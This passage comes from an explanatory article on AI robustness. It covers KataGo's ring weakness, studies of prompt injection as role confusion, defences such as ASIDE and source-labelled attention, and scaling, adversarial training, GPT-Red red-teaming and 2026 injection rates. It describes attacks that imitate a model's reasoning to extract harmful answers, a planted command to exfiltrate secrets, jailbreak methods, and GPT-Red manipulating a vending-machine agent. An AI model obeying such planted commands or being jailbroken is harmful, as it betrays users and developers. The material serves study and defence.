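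As the transformer trained, it became better at Go but more vulnerable to ring attacks. An early, weak version of KataGo also resisted the ring adversary better than later versions did, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring.

In other games, too, programs of similar strength can differ in robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that two closely matched programs for a digital card game ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, and that search improved robustness. The study trained only one such opponent for each defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

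### Would a general reasoner find its own flaw?

Two years before the attack on KataGo, Casper (2020) argued in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that even a superintelligent system could make obviously bad choices in unusual situations. Casper uses "Achilles heel" to mean a lasting flaw that design or training can introduce and that causes failures in rare situations while hardly affecting normal performance.

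If rings matter in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000, removing KataGo's ring weakness would raise its win rate in ordinary play by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training for average strength therefore does almost nothing to remove it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu called such programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Casper, however, was mainly interested in flaws in how a system makes decisions rather than in how it judges a position. One example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent two closed boxes. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only box A, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice can cause. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than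 taking only box A, so the agent takes both, and box A is almost certainly empty. Casper notes that the agent would gladly have rewritten itself beforehand to take only box A, but still takes both when it has to choose.

The agent in this example understands its problem and acts on the faulty principle anyway, though philosophers disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake. The example gives limited support to the claim that such flaws last, because an agent that could rewrite itself in time would remove this one.

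Casper acknowledges the opposing intuition that if a human can recognise a choice as bad, a more intelligent system should too. KataGo is a poor test of this because it can't study its lost games, work out what they have in common and play differently next time, which is roughly how Pelrine learnt the attack. A professional who lost two games to the same trick would probably avoid it in the third, but the frozen KataGo played thousands of games without learning from them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. A general reasoner might do better still if it could form the concept of a ring, since one explanation would cover every variant of the attack.

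But a system has to find out that it has failed before it can correct itself. In Go, the final result shows a loss, but KataGo was over 99% confident of winning for most of the games it lost, and in many other tasks the system is never told the result. Fixing a flaw is also harder than finding it. Wu recalled in the forum thread that he had noticed KataGo misjudging the rings in 2020 or 2021, before anyone had trained an adversary to exploit the flaw. KataGo was still losing to new ring attacks in 2024, after more than a year of targeted training.

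A general reasoner could instead leave the flawed stage alone and follow a rule that avoids its mistakes. Wang and colleagues' rule about passing was a fix of this kind, although people wrote it, not the system. With the rule, KataGo lost none of 1,600 games against the first attack. But the rule also forced KataGo to play in some positions where the right move was to pass, and another adversary learnt to set up those positions and win.

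## Is prompt injection an error of perception or of judgement?

KataGo's losses can be traced to its network, which gives a doomed ring of stones a high value. The error is harder to locate when a language model obeys a command planted in a web page. The model may have misidentified the command as the user's, or it may have correctly identified the page as the source and followed the command anyway.

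A language model receives all text, including its own reasoning, as one stream of tokens. The software around the model divides this stream with role tags, which mark where each part begins and what kind of text it is. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, reasoning, assistant (the model's answers) and tool (web pages, files and other results from outside software).

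Roles carry different amounts of authority. Under the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, system instructions outrank the user's, and tool output is information that the model should use but never obey. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the model should just summarise the page. The reasoning role is unusual because the model is supposed to trust the text in it and act on it.

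Researchers already knew that swapping instructions between roles often leaves a model's output unchanged. The model may misperceive who is speaking, or it may perceive this correctly and ignore the hierarchy of roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that it misperceives the speaker. They think models infer a text's role mainly from how it sounds, so a command that sounds like it came from a user gets a user's authority.

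### Measuring who seems to be speaking

Ye and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. They trained the probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each wrapped in every role's tags in turn. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only what the tags do to the vectors. Real conversations would not have worked as training data, because text with a reasoning tag nearly always sounds like reasoning too, and a probe might have learned only the style.

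For a token with vector *h*, the probe gives each role *r* the probability

*P*(*r*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all roles

where training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, and the user and tool scores work the same way.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Across four models and 200 other conversations, text that users wrote scored 76% to 88% as user text even under tool tags, and never more than 20% as tool output.

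Position can have a similar effect. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the stream scored nearly 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens later scored about 5%. The model has presumably learnt that system prompts come first.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. Their probe can't establish this. Suppose that two numbers in a vector depend on the tag. Both are +1 under a reasoning tag and −1 under a user tag, but the first also rises by 10 when the text sounds like reasoning. On neutral web text the two are equally informative, so a probe trained on such text might add them. Given reasoning-style text under a user tag, it would get (−1 + 10) + (−1) = 8 and classify the text as reasoning, even though the second number would still correctly indicate the user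 tag.

There is some evidence that models do keep such a record. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell instructions from data in prompts where individual words did not reveal which was which. In ordinary models, the probes became reliable after several layers. Ye and colleagues' probes establish that style strongly affects something that tags also affect, but it is less certain that this is the model's only representation of who is speaking.

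### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

If a model trusts whatever sounds like its own reasoning, an attacker should be able to exploit that trust by imitating the reasoning. Ye and colleagues did this in user messages, using imitation reasoning to argue that a harmful request was acceptable. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of these requests without the imitation reasoning. When it was added, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

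How plausible the argument was hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the user having a lucky coin, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model reworded the imitations to keep the argument and remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing just one two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. If the model had been weighing the argument as an outsider's claim, its plausibility should have affected success a lot and the style should have affected it little.

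The probe scores changed in the same way. In gpt-oss-20b, imitation reasoning scored 79% as reasoning, the model's real reasoning 68%, and the reworded version 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. But half of these attempts used the reworded version, so the trend partly reflects the difference between the two versions.

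The same researchers ran a test closer to ordinary prompt injection, in which an agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a command to send away a file of secrets. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions. Some presented the command as coming from the user, some presented it as tool output, and some gave no source. The researchers measured the user score of the command's own tokens before the model responded. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% at the lowest user scores to 70% at the highest.

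The user score still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the claimed role. In their regression, an increase of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about e^0.6 ≈ 1.8. So even if versions that claimed to come from the user were better attacks, that would not fully explain why the score predicts success.

### Cause or correlation?

These experiments changed the text, which could affect the probe score and the model's behaviour separately. A more convincing framing might raise the user score and also make the model more likely to follow the command for some other reason. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the model's internal vectors while keeping the text the same.

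In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in a data format or in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. A probe could predict which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the instructions' wording.

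The researchers then pushed the model's vectors towards the "system wins" side on four of the conflicts. Pushing along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while using the average of four separate probes' directions raised it to 53.0%. An accurate probe can therefore detect a by-product of the decision, even when another direction in the same vectors controls the decision itself. So it is risky to infer from the user score alone that role confusion causes obedience.

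Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that tags affect behaviour more than the role probes would suggest. They compared how often models followed the system instruction over a conflicting user instruction when it had its own tag and when both instructions were in the user's message. The system tag raised this rate by 20 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, even though tags had hardly changed the perceived role in that model. In the Gemma 4 family, the effect was −3 points for the smallest model tested, +19 for the next and +45 for the largest. Three models from one family are weak evidence that the effect generally grows with size, and two Llama models followed the system prompt less often when it had its own tag. But at least some models perceive the tag well enough to act on it.

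### Registering an attack and obeying it anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found clear signs that eight open models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, noticed planted commands. They trained a probe to predict from each model's state, just before it responded, whether the latest tool output contained such a command. If prompt injection were only an error of perception, a model that obeyed a planted command should show no sign of having noticed it.

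They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case with an injection higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98, even on kinds of attack, task and system prompt that they had not trained on. The researchers also had a language model rewrite attacks until the attacks succeeded against two of the models. The probes still scored at least 0.99, so they could detect the attack from these models' states even when the models obeyed it.

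A probe may find information that the model never uses, so the model's written reasoning is better evidence of an error of judgement. Dong and colleagues examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk.

A model could classify a command as risky and still attribute it to the user, so recognising an attack doesn't rule out role confusion. But Dong and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to various statements. The probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" distinguished cases with an injection from cases without one, with an AUROC of 0.947. So this model can usually identify where a command came from when something raises the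 question, but it may not do so otherwise.

Dong and colleagues then made the models consider it. When the probe detected an injection, they started the model's reasoning with a short passage about planted instructions and let the model continue. The attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B, with little effect on the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

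The passage came after the web page, so it couldn't change the page's vectors. If those vectors represented the command as the user's before the passage was added, they still did afterwards, yet the models mostly stopped obeying the command. So misperceiving the command can't be enough on its own to make a model obey it, though it may still make the model obey by default when nothing prompts it to check. The tests used fixed attacks, so an attacker who anticipated the extra reasoning might succeed more often.

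### Does role confusion persist in newer models?

The Hacker News (2026) reports that attacks with imitation reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with the help of GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Ye and colleagues expected training to make their attack less successful, but argued that models would learn to recognise the pattern without getting better at perceiving roles. The success rates don't show whether this happened. To find out, someone with access to the models' internal vectors would have to run role probes on both.

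Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran an adapted role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how much a planted command resembled system text, whereas Ye and colleagues had mostly measured its resemblance to user text. They compared this with other internal signals, including how much attention shifts from the user's task to the untrusted text and the output of a probe trained only to detect injections. The table shows how well each signal separated attacks from harmless inputs, measured by AUROC.

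| Signal | Qwen, attack obeyed | Qwen, attack resisted | Gemma, attack obeyed | Gemma, attack resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived role | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Shift of attention | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The perceived role was more abnormal when the attack succeeded, as role confusion predicts. The presence probe showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy to detect and resist. Shifts in attention correlated most strongly with success, as expected, since a model has to use a command to follow it.

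The result for Gemma is weaker than it looks. Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the command as authoritative, and 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma included this sentence. The role probe may have responded to it. This is much less of a problem for Qwen, because only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on it included the sentence.

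### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

Zverev and colleagues had earlier introduced a way to measure this from a model's behaviour. They give the model a task and some data, then add an unrelated instruction to one or the other. The model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the task and ignores it in the data. None of the models they tested could do this reliably, and neither better prompts nor ordinary fine-tuning solved the problem.

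Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that the standard architecture can never guarantee it. A model starts by looking up a vector for each token, and the word "send" gets the same vector in a user's request as in a web page. Suppose someone has to tell from a vector alone whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

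½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of vectors are. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect judge would be wrong 1% of the time.

The proof is sound for the vectors a model starts with, but the later ones, which also contain information from the surrounding text and tags, matter more. For those, Pant and colleagues assume that the two sets overlap, and their conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. If the software prevents outsiders from writing real role tags, the tags always show where each token came from, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from keeping track. The argument is better read as a reason not to expect a guarantee from training alone. It doesn't establish how often models must fail, and Pant and colleagues exclude designs that enforce the separation.

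### Marking the source inside the network

ASIDE, a design by Zverev and colleagues, gives each word one vector when it is part of an instruction and another when it is part of data. It splits the vector for a data word into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This preserves the relationships between data words while marking each as data. The application has to label the text as instructions or data.

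The researchers trained six models of up to 13 billion parameters this way on ordinary instructions, with no attacks. The models' separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of normal models with the same training. Average attack success on four sets of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1%, and from 45% to 36%.

ASIDE also allowed a causal test, which the role probes lacked. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that each contained a planted instruction and gave that instruction the vectors for instructions instead of those for data. The model then followed it almost twice as often, even though the words were the same. So the internal mark of a text's source affects whether these models obey the text. This supports the causal part of role confusion, but only for models trained to have such a mark.

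A clear mark on the input helps only if the rest of the network preserves it and has learnt to use it. From the start of ASIDE's processing, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly, yet more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in two of the four sets. Another design adds a learnt offset to the data vectors. A probe could also separate the two kinds of text perfectly at first in that design, but it hardly reduced attacks, and by its later layers they were no easier to tell apart than in a normal model.

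Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and let the source affect attention directly. Their design labels each token as coming from the system, the assistant, the user or an untrusted source. When token *i* attends to token *j*, the usual score gains an extra term that depends only on their sources:

score = (*hᵢ* · *hⱼ*) / √*d* + *b*(source of *i*, source of *j*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. Attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, so a *b* of −5 would make the untrusted token's weight about 150 times smaller relative to the others. The model learns *b* in training, which pushes it strongly down when the assistant attends to untrusted text.

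The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The second column is for a model that had the same training on attacks but no source labels. The last column is for the finished model with the extra attention term switched off.

| Test | No defence | Training only | Source labels | Labels, attention term off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks like those in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
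| New classification tasks | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| New maths problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The labels also helped against attacks optimised using the model's weights. One such attack succeeded 50.7% of the time with no defence, 3.2% with training only and 1.4% with labels. For another, the rates were 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6%.

With the attention term off, the model obeyed planted commands far more often than a model with no defence. The rest of the network had apparently not learnt to resist these commands, because the attention term kept it from reading them. Keeping the network from reading a command is more like covering it up than perceiving it as data. In the training examples and the matching test, the untrusted label covered only the planted command and not the document around it. The developers of a real application wouldn't know where the command is, so they would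 have to label the whole web page as untrusted. Zhang and colleagues found that their models still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, with one exception, but the prompts in that check contained no untrusted documents. It is therefore unclear how well a model trained to avoid reading untrusted text could summarise such a page.

Built-in marks can also fail under a strong enough attack. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) marks untrusted text inside the network in another way. An attacker who could adjust the input vectors directly, without being limited to real words, defeated it on 36 of 50 test items. Adversarial training reduced this to 7. After another 100 training steps, the attacker succeeded on 9, mostly different items. In most of these cases, the attacker forced a particular piece of output without getting the model to follow an instruction. The mark may have kept its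 meaning while the attacker controlled the output by another route.

### How closed is the perception of roles?

The tag on a web page correctly identifies where the text came from, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments it barely changed the role the model perceived. Prompt injection most resembles an illusion in this respect, since measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler doesn't change how they look either.

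But the perceived role did change when the text included a claim about its own source. The same command had a higher user score after a sentence attributing it to the user, and tended to have a low one when the surrounding text presented it as tool output. This seems to count as penetration in Pylyshyn's sense, since the change fits the content of the claim. However, some of the claims copied the chat formats of other models, so the model may have been reacting to familiar patterns rather than to their meaning. Role perception seems to fail because too much information influences it, including an attacker's own account of who is speaking, and because the model gives the one reliable source too little weight. An encapsulated stage, by contrast, fails because relevant information can't get in.

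The order of the text imposes a stricter limit. A page's vectors stay the same once the model has read it, so later reasoning cannot change the role the model perceived. Reasoning can still compensate for a misperceived role, as it did in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

An image encoder is encapsulated in a way that role perception isn't, because an attacked photograph has no label marking it as altered. When a command is planted in a correctly tagged web page, every layer of the model can use the tag to identify the command's source. If the model still obeys the command, the cause is how it has learnt to treat the tag, which training or a better design can change.

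## Have larger models and more training made language models harder to hijack?

If commands planted in outside text succeed because of how a model has learnt to treat that text, more training should make them succeed less often. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their 2026 models obey such commands far less often than earlier ones. But a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways, including its size, its general training and its training on attacks, so researchers have to compare models that differ in little besides size to find out whether size alone helps.

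### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same kind of architecture and training text. The Qwen2.5 models in the study range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion.

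In most of the experiments, the researchers turned these models into classifiers that choose between two labels, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Even the smallest models did well on most of the tasks, so the researchers could compare models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than 1,000. They counted an attack as a success only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

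The attacker could add a short string of tokens to each input. The main attack, GCG, is a white-box method. It uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a string one token at a time and keeps the versions that mislead the model most. A third attack tries random tokens until it succeeds.

Larger models were sometimes more robust. In classifying film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

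In one task, Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 to make them answer harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded less often with each increase in model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training. The researchers think this training explains the pattern, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

### Adversarial training and the arms race

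They tested this explanation by adversarially training the classifiers. In each round, they created 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some normal. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they needed more computation overall because each round took so much more. A large model that started out more robust than a small one usually stayed ahead by about the same proportion.

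Howe and colleagues then asked who benefits if both sides keep spending more. They estimated how much computation an attacker would need to keep succeeding on 2% of emails as the defender trained for longer. The relationship was roughly

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

where *A* is the attacker's computation, *D* is the defender's, and *k* and *s* are constants for each model. For every model size, *s* was below 1, so if both sides doubled their spending, attacks succeeded more often. With an *s* of 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much.

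But *k* was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more compute after the same amount of defensive training. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and an attack that adds ten tokens to an email.

The value of *s* describes how quickly the required computation grows, not which side needs more of it. On the spam task, training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. The attacker used 0.0001% of the pretraining computation on each email, so the training took about as much computation as attacking ten emails, and its protection applied to every later email.

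### What a larger model costs to attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The user writes the prompt, so no third party is hijacking the model, but the attack methods overlap with those used for prompt injection. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation jailbreaks take. They argue that a success rate means little without the amount of computation used, since a model jailbroken on the first attempt and one jailbroken only on the tenth would both score 100% after ten attempts.

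The table shows how often GCG and two attacks that need less computation succeeded within ten steps. In the rewriting attack, another language model revises the request after each refusal. In the template attack, the attacker disguises the request with a standard template, such as a role-play. Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

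| Model | GCG | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after imitating good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after learning from preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The largest Qwen2.5 model resisted GCG better than the smallest but barely resisted the attacks that needed less computation. The computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG from the smallest model to the largest, but only 2.8-fold for the template attack.

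Even the 20-fold increase overstates how much harder the larger model was to attack. Each step of GCG runs the target model about 130 times, so the computation per step grows nearly in proportion to the model's size. The largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest, so attacking it would have taken nearly 15 times as much computation even if it had been no more robust. An attacker can also avoid most of this computation by preparing the attack on a small model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the attacks worked on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and more computation didn't raise the rate much.

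The Tulu 3 results suggest that whether more training makes a model harder to jailbreak depends on the kind of training. The model was most robust after the first stage. The later stages may have made it more useful, but each one also made it easier to jailbreak with almost every method. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the preference data contained few attacks and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but not appropriate refusals.

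### An attacker that improves with its targets

Developers usually hire people to find attacks, which is slow and produces too few examples for training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that finds attacks automatically. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response, and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, alongside a group of defender models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email body, a web page banner or a file. It earned a reward when it made a defender fail in a specified way. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and still completing its original task, so it couldn't succeed by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

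The finished GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. To compare it with people, OpenAI used its own copy of a public prompt injection competition, with scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. In the original competition, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer that would alert the user. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, so part of the gap might be because GPT-Red made more of them. Still, a model that looks safe after human testing may have many weaknesses the testers missed.

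GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised its attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used them on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted most attacks that imitate its own reasoning and failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce its general abilities.

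OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct prompt injection". "Indirect" attacks, which plant commands in web pages, emails and files, worked far more often, however. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's average failure rate on them as 3.77%, about 75 times its rate on direct attacks. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Both score below Sol on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well models help clinicians, so the most capable of the three by that measure was also the most vulnerable to indirect attacks.

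### Small failure rates and many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Sol's rate of 0.05% (*p* = 0.0005), a thousand attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. The table applies the formula to this rate and to two rates for indirect attacks, 3.77% for Sol and a newer figure of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

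| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeeded in one scenario in 2,000 and never succeeded in the rest. The average success rate would still be 0.05%, but repeating an attack on the same scenario would never change the result.

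The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in tests of Anthropic's model, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been similar within ten attempts, at 38%, but much higher within 100, at 99%. Roughly a third of the targets withstood all 100 attempts.

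The formula therefore overstates the danger to any one target, at least when the attacker doesn't learn from earlier failures. An attacker who does learn may succeed more often than the formula predicts. An attacker with many different targets doesn't need to succeed by repeatedly attacking the same one. If the 0.05% rate applied across a thousand varied systems, an attacker who tried each system once per round could expect an average of one success every two rounds, whether or not the attempts were independent.

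Results also depend heavily on what the model is doing, so a single failure rate can hide large differences. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test, but when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, states that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of 18. OpenAI had continued to train against GPT-Red's kind of attack. It has also stopped reporting two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

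Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are even lower in some cases. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card reports no successful attacks on a browser agent across 129 scenarios.

Both companies also publish results from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

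| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Each company's models improved by a large margin, but comparisons between companies are less certain because the safeguards around the models may have differed. In OpenAI's case, the test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from competitions in the first half of 2026. It measures how well a model resists attacks that people have already found, so an attacker who studied Astra itself might do better.

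Google has published less. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that the company had released no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, although the first Gemini 3 model card claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections". Without an attack success rate, outsiders can't tell how large that increase was.

None of these results isolates the effect of size, and none of the companies tested a version of the new model without the training on attacks. But that training is the more likely cause of the gains, since size alone brought no reliable improvement in Howe and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain on the attacks that OpenAI trained it against also supports this explanation.

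### Known attacks and new ones

OpenAI measured Sol's 0.05% failure rate in scenarios kept out of training, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, which had also produced Sol's training examples. KataGo similarly learnt to beat each ring attacker it trained against but still lost to a new one. To find out whether Sol had learnt a more general defence, OpenAI would have to train a new attacker against the finished model. OpenAI reports that further self-play has found new threats that break existing models, and that more training reduced those threats too.

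In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically against 12 recent defences for language models and broke all of them, most more than 90% of the time. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the original tests had reported failure rates near zero. Those tests had used fixed sets of attacks, or weak ones not adapted to the defence. GPT-Red adapts to its targets, so training against it is more demanding than the preparation most of those defences had, but GPT-Red is still only one attacker.

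Training can even make a model more vulnerable to attacks that the training doesn't cover. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and the template attack's hardly changed, from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. GCG uses strings of tokens that look nothing like ordinary language, and the researchers suggest that this mismatch explains the result. The mismatch could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it is a weaker explanation for why GCG's success rate nearly doubled.

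Howe and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. Classifiers trained against GCG, an attack that added tokens at the end of the input, also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved GCG's tokens to 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. Size therefore seems to help by letting a model apply what it has learnt to slightly different attacks.

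Evidence from the newest models is more encouraging. For its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker model it had not used to produce training data, and Astra refused nearly all the requests it should have refused. In longer conversations, Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt and were quite different from those in its training. Jailbreak tests are only indirect evidence about planted commands, but these results suggest that Astra's training taught it more than a list of known attacks.

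In a test closer to prompt injection, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board full of messages urging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, followed these instructions in 52% of runs. That is far above its 3.77% failure rate in the standard tests, though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to make it more tempting. Sol may have learnt to resist commands in emails and web pages without learning to resist similar requests that seem to come from other agents. Astra looked at the board and engaged with it in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. This shows that a model can learn to resist such messages, but OpenAI changed too much between the two models to show which part of the training was responsible.

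The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of attack. Altered photographs can still, more than half the time, make Astra describe a picture the attacker chose. This attack doesn't need a written command, which the model could recognise and resist.

### A test that reported zero

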